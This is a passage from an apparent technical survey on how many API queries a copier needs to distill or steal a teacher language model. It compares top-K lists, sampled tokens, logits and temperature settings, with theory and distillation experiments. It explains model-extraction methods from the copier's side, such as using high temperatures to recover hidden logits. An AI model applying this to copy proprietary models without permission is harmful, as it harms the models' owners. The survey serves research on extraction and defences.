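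In their experiment with Llama models and K = 256, the student's hidden probability rose to 0.078, compared with 0.022 for the teacher and 0.047 for a student trained on full distributions. Adding ordinary cross-entropy on the text reduced the first student's figure to 0.054. Huang and Wei (2026) found the same rise in a method that trains the student on text it writes itself (*Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*). They corrected it by adding a token that stands for everything outside the top 16. For one pair of models, this raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 68.8% to 77.9%.

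If the API returns normalized probabilities, an outside copier can make the same kind of correction. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a correction for lists of 20 tokens, and it works like the ghost token of Anshumann and colleagues. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) reaches a similar loss by splitting the KL into three parts: the total probability of the listed tokens, the proportions among them, and the proportions among the hidden tokens. It drops the last part because the teacher's values aren't available, and no choice of loss can recover them from the list alone.

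Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that rescaled lists consistently worked better than unscaled ones. Khanbayov and Kurban accept that result, because rescaling stops the student from lowering the loss just by shrinking the listed probabilities. But they deny that rescaling controls the total probability of the unlisted tokens when the teacher alone chooses the list. In their experiments on existing text, the choice of teacher and student mattered more than K, and for two Qwen3 pairs the top 1,024 tokens gave slightly better results than the full distribution. A biased target can evidently still train a good model, particularly when the list leaves out very little.

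### Sampled tokens fill in the tail

An API that returns a randomly sampled token and its probability along with the top-K list removes the permanent error. Whenever the sampled token is outside the list, the copier learns that token's probability. After n draws on the same prompt, the expected total probability of the tokens still unseen is at most (A − K)/(en), and it never exceeds the total probability outside the list.

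The hidden tokens can take many draws to appear. Suppose the tokens missing from a list have a total probability of 0.176. If 20 equally likely tokens share it, about 142 draws reduce the expected unknown probability to 0.05. If 1,000 tokens share it, it takes about 7,150. In the worst case the list saves few queries, because the rate is still of order SA/n when K is much smaller than A. In the running example, adding a top-5 list to sampled-probability access only lowers the number of queries that guarantees the target from 368,000 to about 339,000. The list saves far more queries when the teacher puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

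This requires the API to give a probability for tokens outside the list, and some APIs may not. OpenAI's *Class*, a documentation page for one of its programming libraries, describes the value as the token's log-probability "if it is within the top 20 most likely tokens." If a token outside the list comes without a value, the copier can still count how often it appears. The error at the prompt is then about ½√(h(A − K)/n), where h is the hidden probability. This error falls at the slow rate for sampled tokens, but with h = 0.176 the copier needs only about a sixth as many draws to reach the same error as it would by counting the whole row.

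Training methods can combine top-K lists with sampled tokens without bias by using exact values for the listed tokens and random draws for the rest. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) tests this on an artificial vocabulary of 200 tokens. The average gradient over 4,000 rounds of sampling was within 0.2% of the full-distribution gradient, while the gradient from rescaled top-K lists was off by 63%.

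In *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for students that train on their own text. Adding one token sampled from the student to the student's own top 16 raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.1%. *ResOPD* (2026) also adds a sampled correction to the teacher's top-K list. Like other methods that train on the student's own text, both need an API that scores tokens the copier supplies.

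### How much a token alone can reveal

Some interfaces return only a token but let the customer change settings that affect which token it is. The returned token can then depend on logits that the API never shows. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on how many such tokens a copier needs to recover all the logits at one prompt.

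Each answer is one of A tokens, so it carries at most log₂ A bits of information, however the copier chooses the query. If each logit could be anywhere in a range of width B, specifying it to within ε takes about log₂(B/ε) bits. Dividing the total for A logits by the information in one answer gives at least

A log₂(B/ε) / log₂ A

queries. For Qwen3's vocabulary, a range of 100 and a precision of 0.01, that is about 117,000 queries for a single prompt.

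The calculation assumes that the logits are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in the range. Carlini and colleagues call this unrealistic because most logits probably cluster together. A copier who knows roughly where they cluster needs fewer bits, so the real minimum could be lower. A small TV also requires far less than recovering every logit to within 0.01, since most tokens have almost no probability.

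For random draws, counting bits can greatly underestimate the number of queries a copier needs. In the running example, recording each of the 49,000 free probabilities to ten bits takes 490,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50 carries at most 5.6 bits. Dividing the two gives about 87,000 queries, but the teacher that is hardest to copy requires about 3.1 million, because most of what a random draw reveals is noise.

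## Replace the prompt count when prompts cannot be listed

The earlier worst-case bounds are useless for a real language model because they contain S, the number of possible prompts. Qwen3's vocabulary allows more than 10¹⁰³ prompts of 20 tokens, so S/n stays far above 1 for any number of queries a copier could pay for. Long prompts also rarely repeat, so a student that stored the teacher's answers in a table would have to guess the answer to almost every new prompt, even after a billion answers with full distributions.

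Real students do much better because a teacher's answers to different prompts are related. For example, what follows "The cat sat on the" is a good guide to what follows "The dog sat on the". A bound that uses this has to assume something about how the answers are related, and it replaces S with some measure of the teacher's complexity.

### Logits that are linear in known features

In a log-linear model, the teacher's probabilities have the form

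π_θ(a|s) ∝ exp(⟨φ(s,a), θ⟩),

where φ(s,a) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt and the token, θ is a list of d weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The copier can compute φ but doesn't know θ. The number of prompts can be infinite, since the copier only has to find d weights. The table model is the special case with a separate feature for each of its SA entries.

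Suppose that 100 numbers describe each prompt and that each of 50 tokens has its own 100 weights. The copier needs to learn only 4,900 of these 5,000 weights, because adding the same 100 numbers to every token's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. With full-distribution access, each answer gives 49 log-ratios between token probabilities, each a linear equation in the weights. As long as no prompt's description is a linear combination of the others, 100 answers determine the teacher's probabilities at every possible prompt. A record with only the sampled token's probability gives one equation, so the copier needs about 4,900 records.

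A copier that sees only sampled tokens can never solve for the weights exactly, but it can estimate them by maximum likelihood. For a fixed teacher and a large number of records n, a classical approximation puts the expected KL of this estimate at about d/(2n), where d is the number of free weights. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then bounds the average TV at about ½√(d/n). With 4,900 weights, lowering this bound to 0.05 takes 490,000 records. For the running example's table, which has 49,000 free entries, the same formula gives 4.9 million records, close to the 5 million from the main term of the counting bound.

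Zhao and Zhu suggest a different route from weights to probabilities. If no feature list is longer than M (in ordinary Euclidean length), they prove that two log-linear models satisfy

TV(π_θ, π_θ′ | ρ) ≤ M‖θ − θ′‖

for any distribution of prompts. The proof first shows that the KL at a prompt is at most 2M · TV · ‖θ − θ′‖. Pinsker's inequality bounds TV² by half of this, and dividing by TV leaves the result.

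They also conjecture that a copier's error in estimating the weights, ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖, is at least of order √(d/n) with sampled tokens and at least of order d/n with sampled probabilities. Even if proved, neither rate would directly give a lower bound on TV, because the inequality above only shows that a small error in the weights guarantees a small TV. A large error in the weights may hardly affect the probabilities.

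The inequality can also be very loose. For one prompt with 50 equally likely tokens and a million draws, each estimated log-probability is typically off by 0.007. The vector of all 50 errors has a length of 0.05, so the inequality bounds the TV by about 0.05, but the actual TV is about 0.003.

The conjectured d/n rate can hold only for unfavourable features and prompts, such as those of the table, where a record about one entry gives no information about the others. In the 100-feature example, the error drops to zero once the copier has enough independent equations, rather than falling gradually as d/n.

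Noise, whether accidental or added as a defence, removes this sudden drop. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) compare exact and noisy answers for a linear function of d inputs. The copier can solve for the function after d exact answers, but if each answer contains independent noise, it needs on the order of 1/ε queries to reach a squared error of ε. For ordinary least squares, the average squared error after n queries is dσ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the copier needs 100,000 queries to reach a typical error of 0.01, compared with 1,000 to recover the function exactly without noise.

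### Where the student identifies the teacher

Behrens and Zdeborová observed the drop in an experiment in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025). They trained linear classifiers on random inputs with random labels, so the teacher could only memorize its data. A student then saw the teacher's logits for 80% of the examples and had to predict the labels of the rest, which could not be inferred from any pattern in the data.

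With two classes and 1,600 input dimensions, the theory predicts that the student recovers the teacher's weights once it has seen 1,600 examples. In the experiment, its accuracy on the hidden labels reached 99% after about 1,610 examples. There is no closed formula for more than two classes, but in tests with 2 to 50 classes the threshold stayed proportional to the number of input dimensions and didn't grow with the number of classes. More classes mean more weights to find, but each soft label also contains more numbers.

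The results are less clear-cut for nonlinear teachers. A student network with one hidden layer could fit the soft labels it had seen without matching the teacher elsewhere, but with enough data its accuracy on the labels it had not seen jumped to 100% during training. Behrens and Zdeborová also fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher to assign 6,000 random number sequences to 1,000 random classes. No student fully recovered this teacher. Students that saw the soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the others correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

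A language model's output layer is also linear, but its features are numbers that the rest of the network computes from the prompt, and an outside copier usually can't compute them. The linear count is therefore realistic mainly when the teacher is a public model with only its output layer replaced. For other teachers, the copier also has to learn the features.

### A list of candidate models

A second approach makes no assumption about features. Suppose the copier has a list of N candidate models that includes the teacher. The copier collects n whole responses to random prompts and picks the candidate that gives those responses the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood again, which is equivalent to minimizing the log loss.

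A wrong candidate can win only if it gives the data at least as much probability as the teacher does. The chance of this is at most (1 − h²)ⁿ. Here h² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is one minus the sum of √(P · P\*) over all combinations of prompt and response, where P and P\* are the probabilities under the candidate and the teacher. Adding up the chances for all N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner has h² ≤ ln(N/δ)/n. Since TV is at most √2 · h, this gives

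TV ≤ √(2 ln(N/δ)/n).

If the copier knows that the teacher is one of 1,000 public models, about 9,200 responses are enough for a TV of 0.05 with 99% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts or the size of the vocabulary. It applies to whole responses of any length, so the copier doesn't have to add up errors token by token.

A deterministic teacher is much easier to copy. If the candidates are deterministic too, a candidate that disagrees with the teacher on a fraction q of the prompts matches all n responses with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chosen candidate's error is then at most ln(N/δ)/n, and the copier with 1,000 candidates needs only about 230 responses. This bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, the same change as in the table model.

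Real students choose from far more than 1,000 candidates. A student with a billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) versions, so ln N is about 11 billion. The bound is then about 9 trillion responses from a random teacher and 220 billion from a deterministic one. That many responses are enough for a student that starts with no preference among its versions, but the bound doesn't show that copying requires them all. In practice, only a tiny part of the list matters for a pre-trained student, but nobody knows how to count that part in advance.

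The table model also fits this framework. If each of its SA entries has ten bits, ln N is about 6.9 SA and the error bound is again of order √(SA/n).

### How response length enters

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* studies this kind of student in imitation learning, where the learner tries to earn nearly as much reward as the expert it copies. For a copier, the reward could be a score on a task. Let R be the largest total reward one response can earn and H the number of tokens in that response.

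An older analysis bounded the average error per token, then assumed that one mistake could ruin the rest of the response. For deterministic experts, it bounded the lost reward at order RH ln N/n, where H is the response length. The new analysis compares whole responses under the log loss, which reduces the bound to order R ln N/n. If a response earns a single point for a correct final answer, the bound no longer depends on its length. If every token can earn a point, R equals H, so the number of responses needed grows in proportion to length instead of its square. For 200 tokens, the factor falls from 40,000 to 200.

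For random experts, the paper shows that the number of responses the student needs must grow with the square of the length in the worst case when every token can earn a point. The Hellinger bound above has the same dependence. To lose less than one point out of H, the student needs a TV of about 1/H, and if TV falls as 1/√n, reaching that level takes on the order of H² responses. The dependence becomes linear again if the student can recover from a bad token without losing much reward.

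These results assume that the student uses the same weights at every position, as language models do. If each position has its own model, the logarithms of the sizes of the H lists add up, so the results depend on length a second time. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* studies tables that are separate at each position, and there the results depend on the number of prompts again too. A table with S prompts and A tokens has A^S deterministic versions at each position, so ln N over all H positions is HS ln A.

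In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students trained with the log loss did about equally well at every episode length tested, or slightly better on longer episodes in the game. Simplified language generation experiments showed roughly the same results, though less clearly.

For a copier, the bound's main weakness is that it assumes the teacher is on the list of candidates. A student much smaller than its teacher can't represent it exactly, so the bound needs an extra term for the error that would remain in even the best version of the student. The calculation also assumes that the copier can find the best candidate, which may take an impractical amount of computing.

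### When a few hundred samples are not enough

The noisy parity problem shows how large the gap between data and computing requirements can be. A teacher writes 200 random bits, then a final bit that depends on a secret subset of the 200 positions. If the subset contains an odd number of ones, the final bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it is 0 with probability 0.9.

There are 2²⁰⁰ possible subsets, so ln N is only 139. A wrong subset predicts the same final bit as the right one for half of all texts, which makes 1 − h² equal to 0.8. By the argument above, about 640 random texts are enough to identify the right subset with 99% confidence. But checking all 2²⁰⁰ subsets is impossible, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method of finding the right one exists. A subset that is wrong in even one position predicts the final bit no better than a coin toss, so the fit does not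 improve gradually as a guess gets closer to the right subset.

The copier avoids this difficulty if the API returns the probability of the final bit, because a value of 0.9 or 0.1 reveals the true parity. Each text then gives an exact linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve a few hundred such equations almost instantly. Random prompts are good enough for this.

The copier can also find the secret subset by choosing its prompts, even without probabilities. It sends 200 zeros and reads the final bit, then changes one position at a time to a one. The answer changes only for positions in the secret subset. Because the answers are noisy, the copier sends each prompt 15 times and takes the majority answer, which makes the whole result correct with over 99% probability.

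| Access | Prompts | Records | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | random | about 640 | no efficient method known |
| Sampled token | chosen | about 3,000 | counting answers |
| Token and probability | random | about 210 | solving linear equations |
| Token and probability | chosen | 201 | comparing answers |

The copier who chooses prompts and sees only tokens uses nearly five times as many records as the minimum for random texts, but can carry out the calculation. A seller who compares only sample counts would wrongly conclude that copying from random texts is easier.

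A teacher needs very little memory to produce these texts, because it only has to track its position and whether the count so far is odd or even. Simple teachers can therefore be hard to copy from random text. In the theoretical work on language models with simple structure, the copier can choose how a text begins.

### Low-rank probabilities

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) uses a table with a row for every possible continuation of a text and a column for every possible beginning of a given length. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns that can produce all the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If the rank is r, the right combination of the columns for r well-chosen beginnings gives the copier the probability of every continuation after any beginning.

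Hidden Markov models have this property. Such a model moves at random among r hidden states and outputs a token that depends on its current state. The beginning of a text affects the continuation only through the probabilities of the r states, so the rank is at most r.

In this form of sampled-token access, the copier chooses a beginning and receives one randomly sampled continuation. Liu and Moitra proved that, with high probability, the copier can then produce a student whose distribution over whole texts has a TV of at most ε from the teacher's. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/ε. An earlier algorithm required an additional condition that some low-rank models don't satisfy.

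The algorithm keeps a small set of beginnings for each position. It chooses them so that the continuation probabilities after any other beginning are a linear combination of the probabilities after the chosen ones, with no coefficient larger than 1 in absolute value. It also estimates how the coefficients change when a token is added to the text. A student can then generate text by repeatedly drawing a token and updating the coefficients.

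Small errors in the estimates could compound and make such a student's predictions useless. If each update doubled the error, an error of one in a billion would exceed 1 after 30 tokens. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimization problem after each token to move the student's prediction to the closest allowed one, as measured by KL. Unlike TV, KL has a property that stops these corrections from amplifying earlier errors. The student needs more computation to generate text, but no further queries to the teacher.

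Real language models don't have low rank in this sense. If a model must repeat a string of 20 random bits, each string has a different continuation. No column of the table is then a combination of the others, so the rank is 2²⁰, or about a million. Different beginnings generated by an ordinary language model also lead to almost completely different continuations. A bound that is polynomial in the rank is then no better than one that is polynomial in the number of prompts.

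### Low-rank logits

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the repeating model's logit for a token at the i-th step of the answer is a constant times the i-th bit of the string times the token. The beginning contributes 20 numbers and the continuation selects one of them, so the rank of the logits is 20 instead of a million.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) builds its theory on this difference. Its logit matrices have a row for each beginning h and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. Each entry is the logit of z after the text h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For "The cat sat on the", the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A model has logit rank d if none of these matrices has a rank above d.

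Low logit rank is a stronger condition than a narrow output layer. An output layer with d inputs would limit the rank to d if the logit matrix's columns covered only the next token, but they also cover the model's predictions after every longer continuation. A logit rank of d means that d numbers summarize everything about the beginning of a text that affects later predictions. Such a model is equivalent to a simple network that stores d numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on each new token, and computes the next logits as a linear function of the result.

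Noisy parity also has a low logit rank, because the parity of a whole text is the product of a sign for its beginning and a sign for its continuation. Golowich and colleagues note that rank 2 suffices to encode the problem. A low rank is therefore not enough to make learning from random samples efficient, so their copier sends the model texts of its choice and receives the logits of all possible next tokens.

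Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. For each position, it keeps a list of test continuations, starting with one from a text the teacher wrote.
2. It samples many beginnings from the teacher, adds the test continuations to each and asks for the logits. From these it picks a small set of beginnings whose rows can produce nearly all the others.
3. It takes new texts from the teacher and tries to predict their logits by combining the rows in the set. A linear program finds the coefficients for all positions at once and keeps each of them between −2 and 2, which prevents errors from growing exponentially with length.
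4. It compares the predictions with the teacher's logits. If one is badly wrong, it adds the continuation that exposed the error to the test list and starts again from step 2.

The restarts must end because each new test continuation reveals a direction that the earlier ones missed, and a d-dimensional space has only about d such directions, up to logarithmic factors. Once all the tests pass, the student uses the same linear program to generate its own text.

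For texts of T tokens, the number of queries is of order T¹³d⁴A/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. (The main theorem has A⁴ in place of A, but the calculation in its proof gives A.) Computing time is also polynomial. With T = 10, d = 10, A = 50 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 8 × 10²³ queries. The result is important because the number of queries doesn't grow exponentially with length, but the formula is useless for planning how many queries to make. The analysis wasn't designed to produce a small exponent.

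### Getting logits from sampled tokens

A copier without access to logits can estimate them by sending the same text many times and counting how often each token comes back. Rare tokens require many draws. Golowich and colleagues show that if the centred logits lie between −λ and λ, the number of draws needed for each text grows as e^(2λ), a factor of about 500 million when λ = 10.

Raising the temperature can greatly reduce the number of draws the copier needs. At a temperature of 10, the same logits shrink to between −1 and 1, and the factor falls to about 7. The copier then has to multiply its estimates by 10 to recover the original logits. This also multiplies the errors by 10, so it needs 100 times as many draws for the same precision. Even so, the total number of draws is about 650,000 times smaller than at a temperature of 1. Hiding the logits therefore conceals much less if the seller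 allows very high temperatures.

Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a copier that cannot control the temperature can efficiently learn low-logit-rank models from tokens sampled after beginnings it chooses. Liu and Moitra's algorithm does this for models with low-rank probabilities, but its optimization step relies on a convexity that is lost when the logits are low-rank instead. An efficient method that reached extremely small errors would also solve an apparently open problem about learning certain yes-or-no functions from queries.

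### How well real models fit

No real model has an exactly low logit rank, so the theorem allows the logits to differ from a low-rank matrix by a small amount on average. Golowich and colleagues take this average over spliced texts, which join the beginning of one typical text to the continuation of another. The algorithm sends the teacher the same kind of text. The match matters because a model might fit a low-rank pattern on ordinary text and depart from it completely on strange inputs.

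The fit was measured on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. For ranks d between 5 and 500, the average error fell roughly as d^(−0.1). The error was nearly the same with only a half or a quarter of the matrix, which suggests that the pattern isn't due to the particular sample.

The theorem requires the error to fall much faster as the rank d increases. Its guarantee is useful only if the average error is below about d^(−9.5), before counting further factors for text length and vocabulary size. A tenfold increase in rank would have to reduce the error by a factor of 3 billion. In OLMo2-1b it reduces the error by about 21%, and halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as high. Raising the rank doesn't help the copier meet the condition, because the permitted error shrinks far faster than the actual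 error.

The experiment therefore supports approximate low rank, but not at the accuracy the proof requires. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d. Until someone closes the gap, there is no guarantee for OLMo2-1b, and the theorem's query count can't be used as an estimate for any commercial model.

The method can still work where the proof doesn't apply. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on Tinystories-8M, a very small language model, with a rank of 4,000. The copy wrote readable sentences in the style of children's stories, though it also wrote that a bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". Producing readable sentences is a far weaker test than achieving a small total variation distance over whole texts, but a table of prompts and answers couldn't write a new story.

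## Check the rates against measured copying

The theory predicts that a copier needs fewer queries when the API reveals more of the teacher's distribution. In experiments with neural networks, seeing more of the distribution usually helps, but the size of the benefit varies a lot, and in one case the students that saw only text learned the most. Much of this mismatch arises because the theorems assume that the student trains on the same kind of text it will later face, and that training finds a student that fits the data.

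### How much of a skill a student recovers

Nie and colleagues, who derived the bound U_K for top-K lists, also measured how much ability passes to a student. The teacher was the small Qwen3 model from their top-K measurements, Qwen3-0.6B, which they had fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Fine-tuning had raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. Every student started from the original model. The measure of success is the share of the teacher's gain that the student recovers:

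share = (student's accuracy − 4.0%) / (44.6% − 4.0%).

A student with an accuracy of 26.9% has therefore recovered about 56% of the gain. The table gives averages over three training runs. Its KL column shows how far each student is from the teacher on Wikipedia text.

| Training text | Teacher's output | KL | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8.4% |
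| Wikipedia | Top-K list, simple loss | 1.183 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Wikipedia | Top-K list, ranking loss | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Wikipedia | Full logits | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Maths questions | Top-K list | 0.016 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Maths questions | Full logits | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Maths solutions by the teacher | Text only | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96.1% |

The last student trained on only 2,000 solutions. Its accuracy on 500 test problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or 5 points in the share, so the student is roughly level with the teacher.

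On the maths questions, full logits raised the share by 45 points over top-K lists. The top-K student recovered little more than a student that had read Wikipedia without a teacher. One possible explanation is that the students share the teacher's starting weights, so matching its logits on the questions may also pull their weights towards the teacher's and change how they write solutions. Full logits would do this much more effectively, because Qwen3-0.6B computes its logits from 1,024 internal numbers and a top-20 list gives at most 20 equations for them.

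### Why text alone did best

The student that trained on solutions had the least informative kind of access but recovered the most. This is consistent with the theorems because the students trained on different prompts, and in the theory every partial text is a prompt. The students that learned from logits were trained on the teacher's scores for partial questions, but never for partial solutions. A student that has written "3 × 12 =" has to predict what comes next, and the teacher's solutions contain many such positions.

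The bounds assume that each prompt is as common in the training data as in the data used for scoring. If some prompts are more common in scoring, but none by more than a factor of C, the average error in scoring is at most C times the average error on the training distribution. For half-finished solutions, C is infinite because the training data never include them, so even a perfect match on the questions does not limit the error on the solutions.

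A fair comparison of access levels would require the copier to have full logits at every position in the teacher's solutions. It could collect them by sampling a token, adding it to the prompt and querying the teacher again. Nie and colleagues treat this as equivalent to having the teacher generate text. They trained one student on both the solutions and the teacher's logits, and it recovered 102.6%, but training on text alone had already recovered almost everything. Their comparison also doesn't vary the number of queries, so it can't show whether the error falls as 1/√n or 1/n.

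For code, the teacher had learned to solve 29.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, up from 2.0%. Students recovered 46.3% of this gain from top-K lists, 44.4% from full logits and 100% from programs the teacher wrote. The gap between the two kinds of logit access disappeared, while the advantage of generated text remained above 50 points. Nie and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how a skill is encoded, with mathematical reasoning relying more on intermediate steps, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

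All these students had the same size and starting point as their teacher, which probably makes copying unusually easy. In one test with a teacher of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of 600 million, full logits reduced the KL on Wikipedia text only from 0.559 to 0.512, and both top-K methods left it higher than having no teacher. Nie and colleagues didn't measure skills in this test, so it's still unclear how well skills transfer between models of different sizes.

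### A close match can miss the skill

The student that saw full logits on Wikipedia text removed 97% of the KL that remained without a teacher, but recovered only 15.3% of the maths gain. The student that trained on solutions matched the teacher much less closely on Wikipedia text, but recovered nearly all of the maths gain. An inability to do maths has little effect on the average KL over encyclopedia articles.

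The two top-K students that trained on Wikipedia text suggest a second reason, which is that the maths test always takes the student's most likely token, so errors in the rest of the distribution don't affect the score. The student trained with the simple loss recovered 27.8% of the gain even though its KL increased, while the student trained with the ranking loss recovered 7.2% even though its KL fell by 60%. In a related comparison with K = 20, students trained with the simple loss had the same most likely token as the teacher 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for those trained with the ranking loss.

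A close match between student and teacher does guarantee similar skill if it holds over whole responses to the questions that test that skill, but the match must be extremely close. When both answer by random sampling, their success rates can't differ by more than the TV between their distributions over responses. If a student has a KL of 0.010 per token on 100-token solutions, the KL over the whole response is 1.0, and Pinsker's inequality only limits the TV to 0.71. That would still allow the student's success rate to be 71 percentage points lower than the teacher's. Using this bound to guarantee a difference of at most 5 points would require a KL of 0.00005 per token, 200 times smaller.

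A good score on individual tokens can therefore be misleading. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) calls next-token agreement only a local notion of fidelity and compares complete responses instead.

### Full distributions against single labels

If full distributions are more informative, their advantage should be largest when data are scarce. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by varying the amount of data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a student trained on the true labels of 10% of the images reached 35.4% accuracy. Training on the teacher's probabilities for those images raised this by 25.5 points. With the whole dataset, the advantage was only 2.1 points.

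That comparison exaggerates the value of seeing probabilities, because the teacher had trained on the full dataset and its answers carried information about images the student never saw. In a separate test, Lanzillotta and colleagues kept the teacher but replaced its probabilities with hard labels. The gains fell consistently, especially with little data, so the probabilities themselves help.

This agrees with the theory in one respect. The errors in the table model all approach zero, so the absolute advantage of full distributions eventually shrinks. But the theory also predicts that the ratio between the errors grows. Accuracy on true labels can't test that prediction, because the teacher's own mistakes limit how far the student can improve.

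One measurement comes closer to a rate. Students trained on full probabilities agreed with the teacher more on training images than on new ones, and this gap shrank roughly as 1/√n rather than 1/n. Lanzillotta and colleagues note that the training settings were not ideal. The 1/n rate depends on prompts repeating, which new images almost never do, and full probabilities don't remove the error that comes from having to generalize.

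For language models, the benefit of full distributions is less consistent. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, compared students that trained on sampled tokens with students that trained on full distributions. They also tried mixing the two losses. These are average scores on reasoning, mathematics or coding benchmarks, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

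| Teacher and student | Sampled tokens | Full distributions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 to 1 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 3 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 to 1.5 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 to 1.3 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

Full distributions helped the small Llama student a lot, the maths and coding students slightly, and the larger Qwen student not at all. These differences don't measure how many queries the better access saves. To measure that, an experiment would have to vary the amount of data until a student trained with full distributions and one trained without them reached the same score.

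The mixture did best, which is surprising because sampled tokens add no information to the full distribution. In the case Wang and colleagues examined most closely, adding sampled tokens made the student match the teacher less well on the teacher's text but better on text the student wrote. The difference between the student's errors on these two kinds of text is called exposure bias. It arises because the student trains on the teacher's text but has to continue its own, including its mistakes.

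Wang and colleagues argue that the mixture helps because some positions have far fewer acceptable tokens than others. A wrong operator can ruin a calculation, whereas "great" and "excellent" are often interchangeable. Single labels make the student more confident, which helps where few tokens are acceptable, and full distributions preserve variety elsewhere. With unlimited data and a sufficiently large student, both losses would produce the same probabilities, so the mixture's advantage must come from limits on data, capacity or training. Changing the temperature alone did not consistently work as well as the mixture.

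### When the teacher scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use, by training the student on text it writes itself (*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, 2026). According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most common version uses only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student wrote, which is enough to estimate the reverse KL.

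For a copier whose API scores supplied text, this method can be very efficient. Kevin Lu tested it in *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in October 2025. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, first trained on answers to 400,000 prompts and reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts and four student answers to each. Lu extrapolated the earlier trend to estimate that ordinary training on teacher-written answers would need about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%. Nobody ran that longer training in this comparison, so the saving is an estimate.

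In another experiment, a student approximately matched its teacher after training on a single prompt. The teacher graded 5,120 student answers to this prompt, so the student was trained on a very large number of different partial texts, and counting only the prompt would badly underestimate its training data. The case was also favourable, because Thinking Machines had made the teacher by further training the same base model.

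Scoring more tokens at each position may add little. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring one token sampled from the student with scoring the student's 1, 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. The sampled token did about as well as the longer lists, and the only option that did clearly worse was scoring the single most likely token. A fixed choice of token biases the training, as it does with top-K lists from the teacher, while random draws are right on average.

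The choice of teacher mattered far more. A student of 1.5 billion parameters closed over 80% of the performance gap when its teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. The student didn't improve with a slightly stronger teacher of 7 billion parameters. Both teachers' scores were informative. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the first teacher scored the correct answer higher with a probability of 0.73, and the second with a probability of 0.75. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger teacher's signals partly cancelled out across positions, but they haven't tested this directly.

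On-policy distillation also works less well on long answers. Li and colleagues had the successful teacher finish answers that the student had begun. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its continuations were correct more often than the student's by 37 percentage points, but after 16,000 tokens the difference was only 2 points. By then the student's text was probably so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher could no longer correct it. More scores on such text would be of little use to a copier.

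Training a student on teacher-written answers first can improve later on-policy training. When Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 responses, on-policy training was more stable and reached a higher final accuracy than it did without this step.

### When training fails to find the copy

The upper bounds for full distributions assume that the student matches the teacher on every prompt in the data. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that ordinary neural-network training can fail to achieve this. They used full logits on CIFAR-100 to distill an image classifier into a second network with the same architecture. A perfect copy was possible in principle, because the student could have had the same weights as the teacher.

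After the usual 300 passes through the data, the student chose the same class as the teacher on only 79% of the training images, and after 5,000 passes on only 83%. The researchers then started students from weighted averages of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training still ended in a poor match. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A perfect solution existed in every case, but training could find it only when the student started close enough to the teacher's weights.

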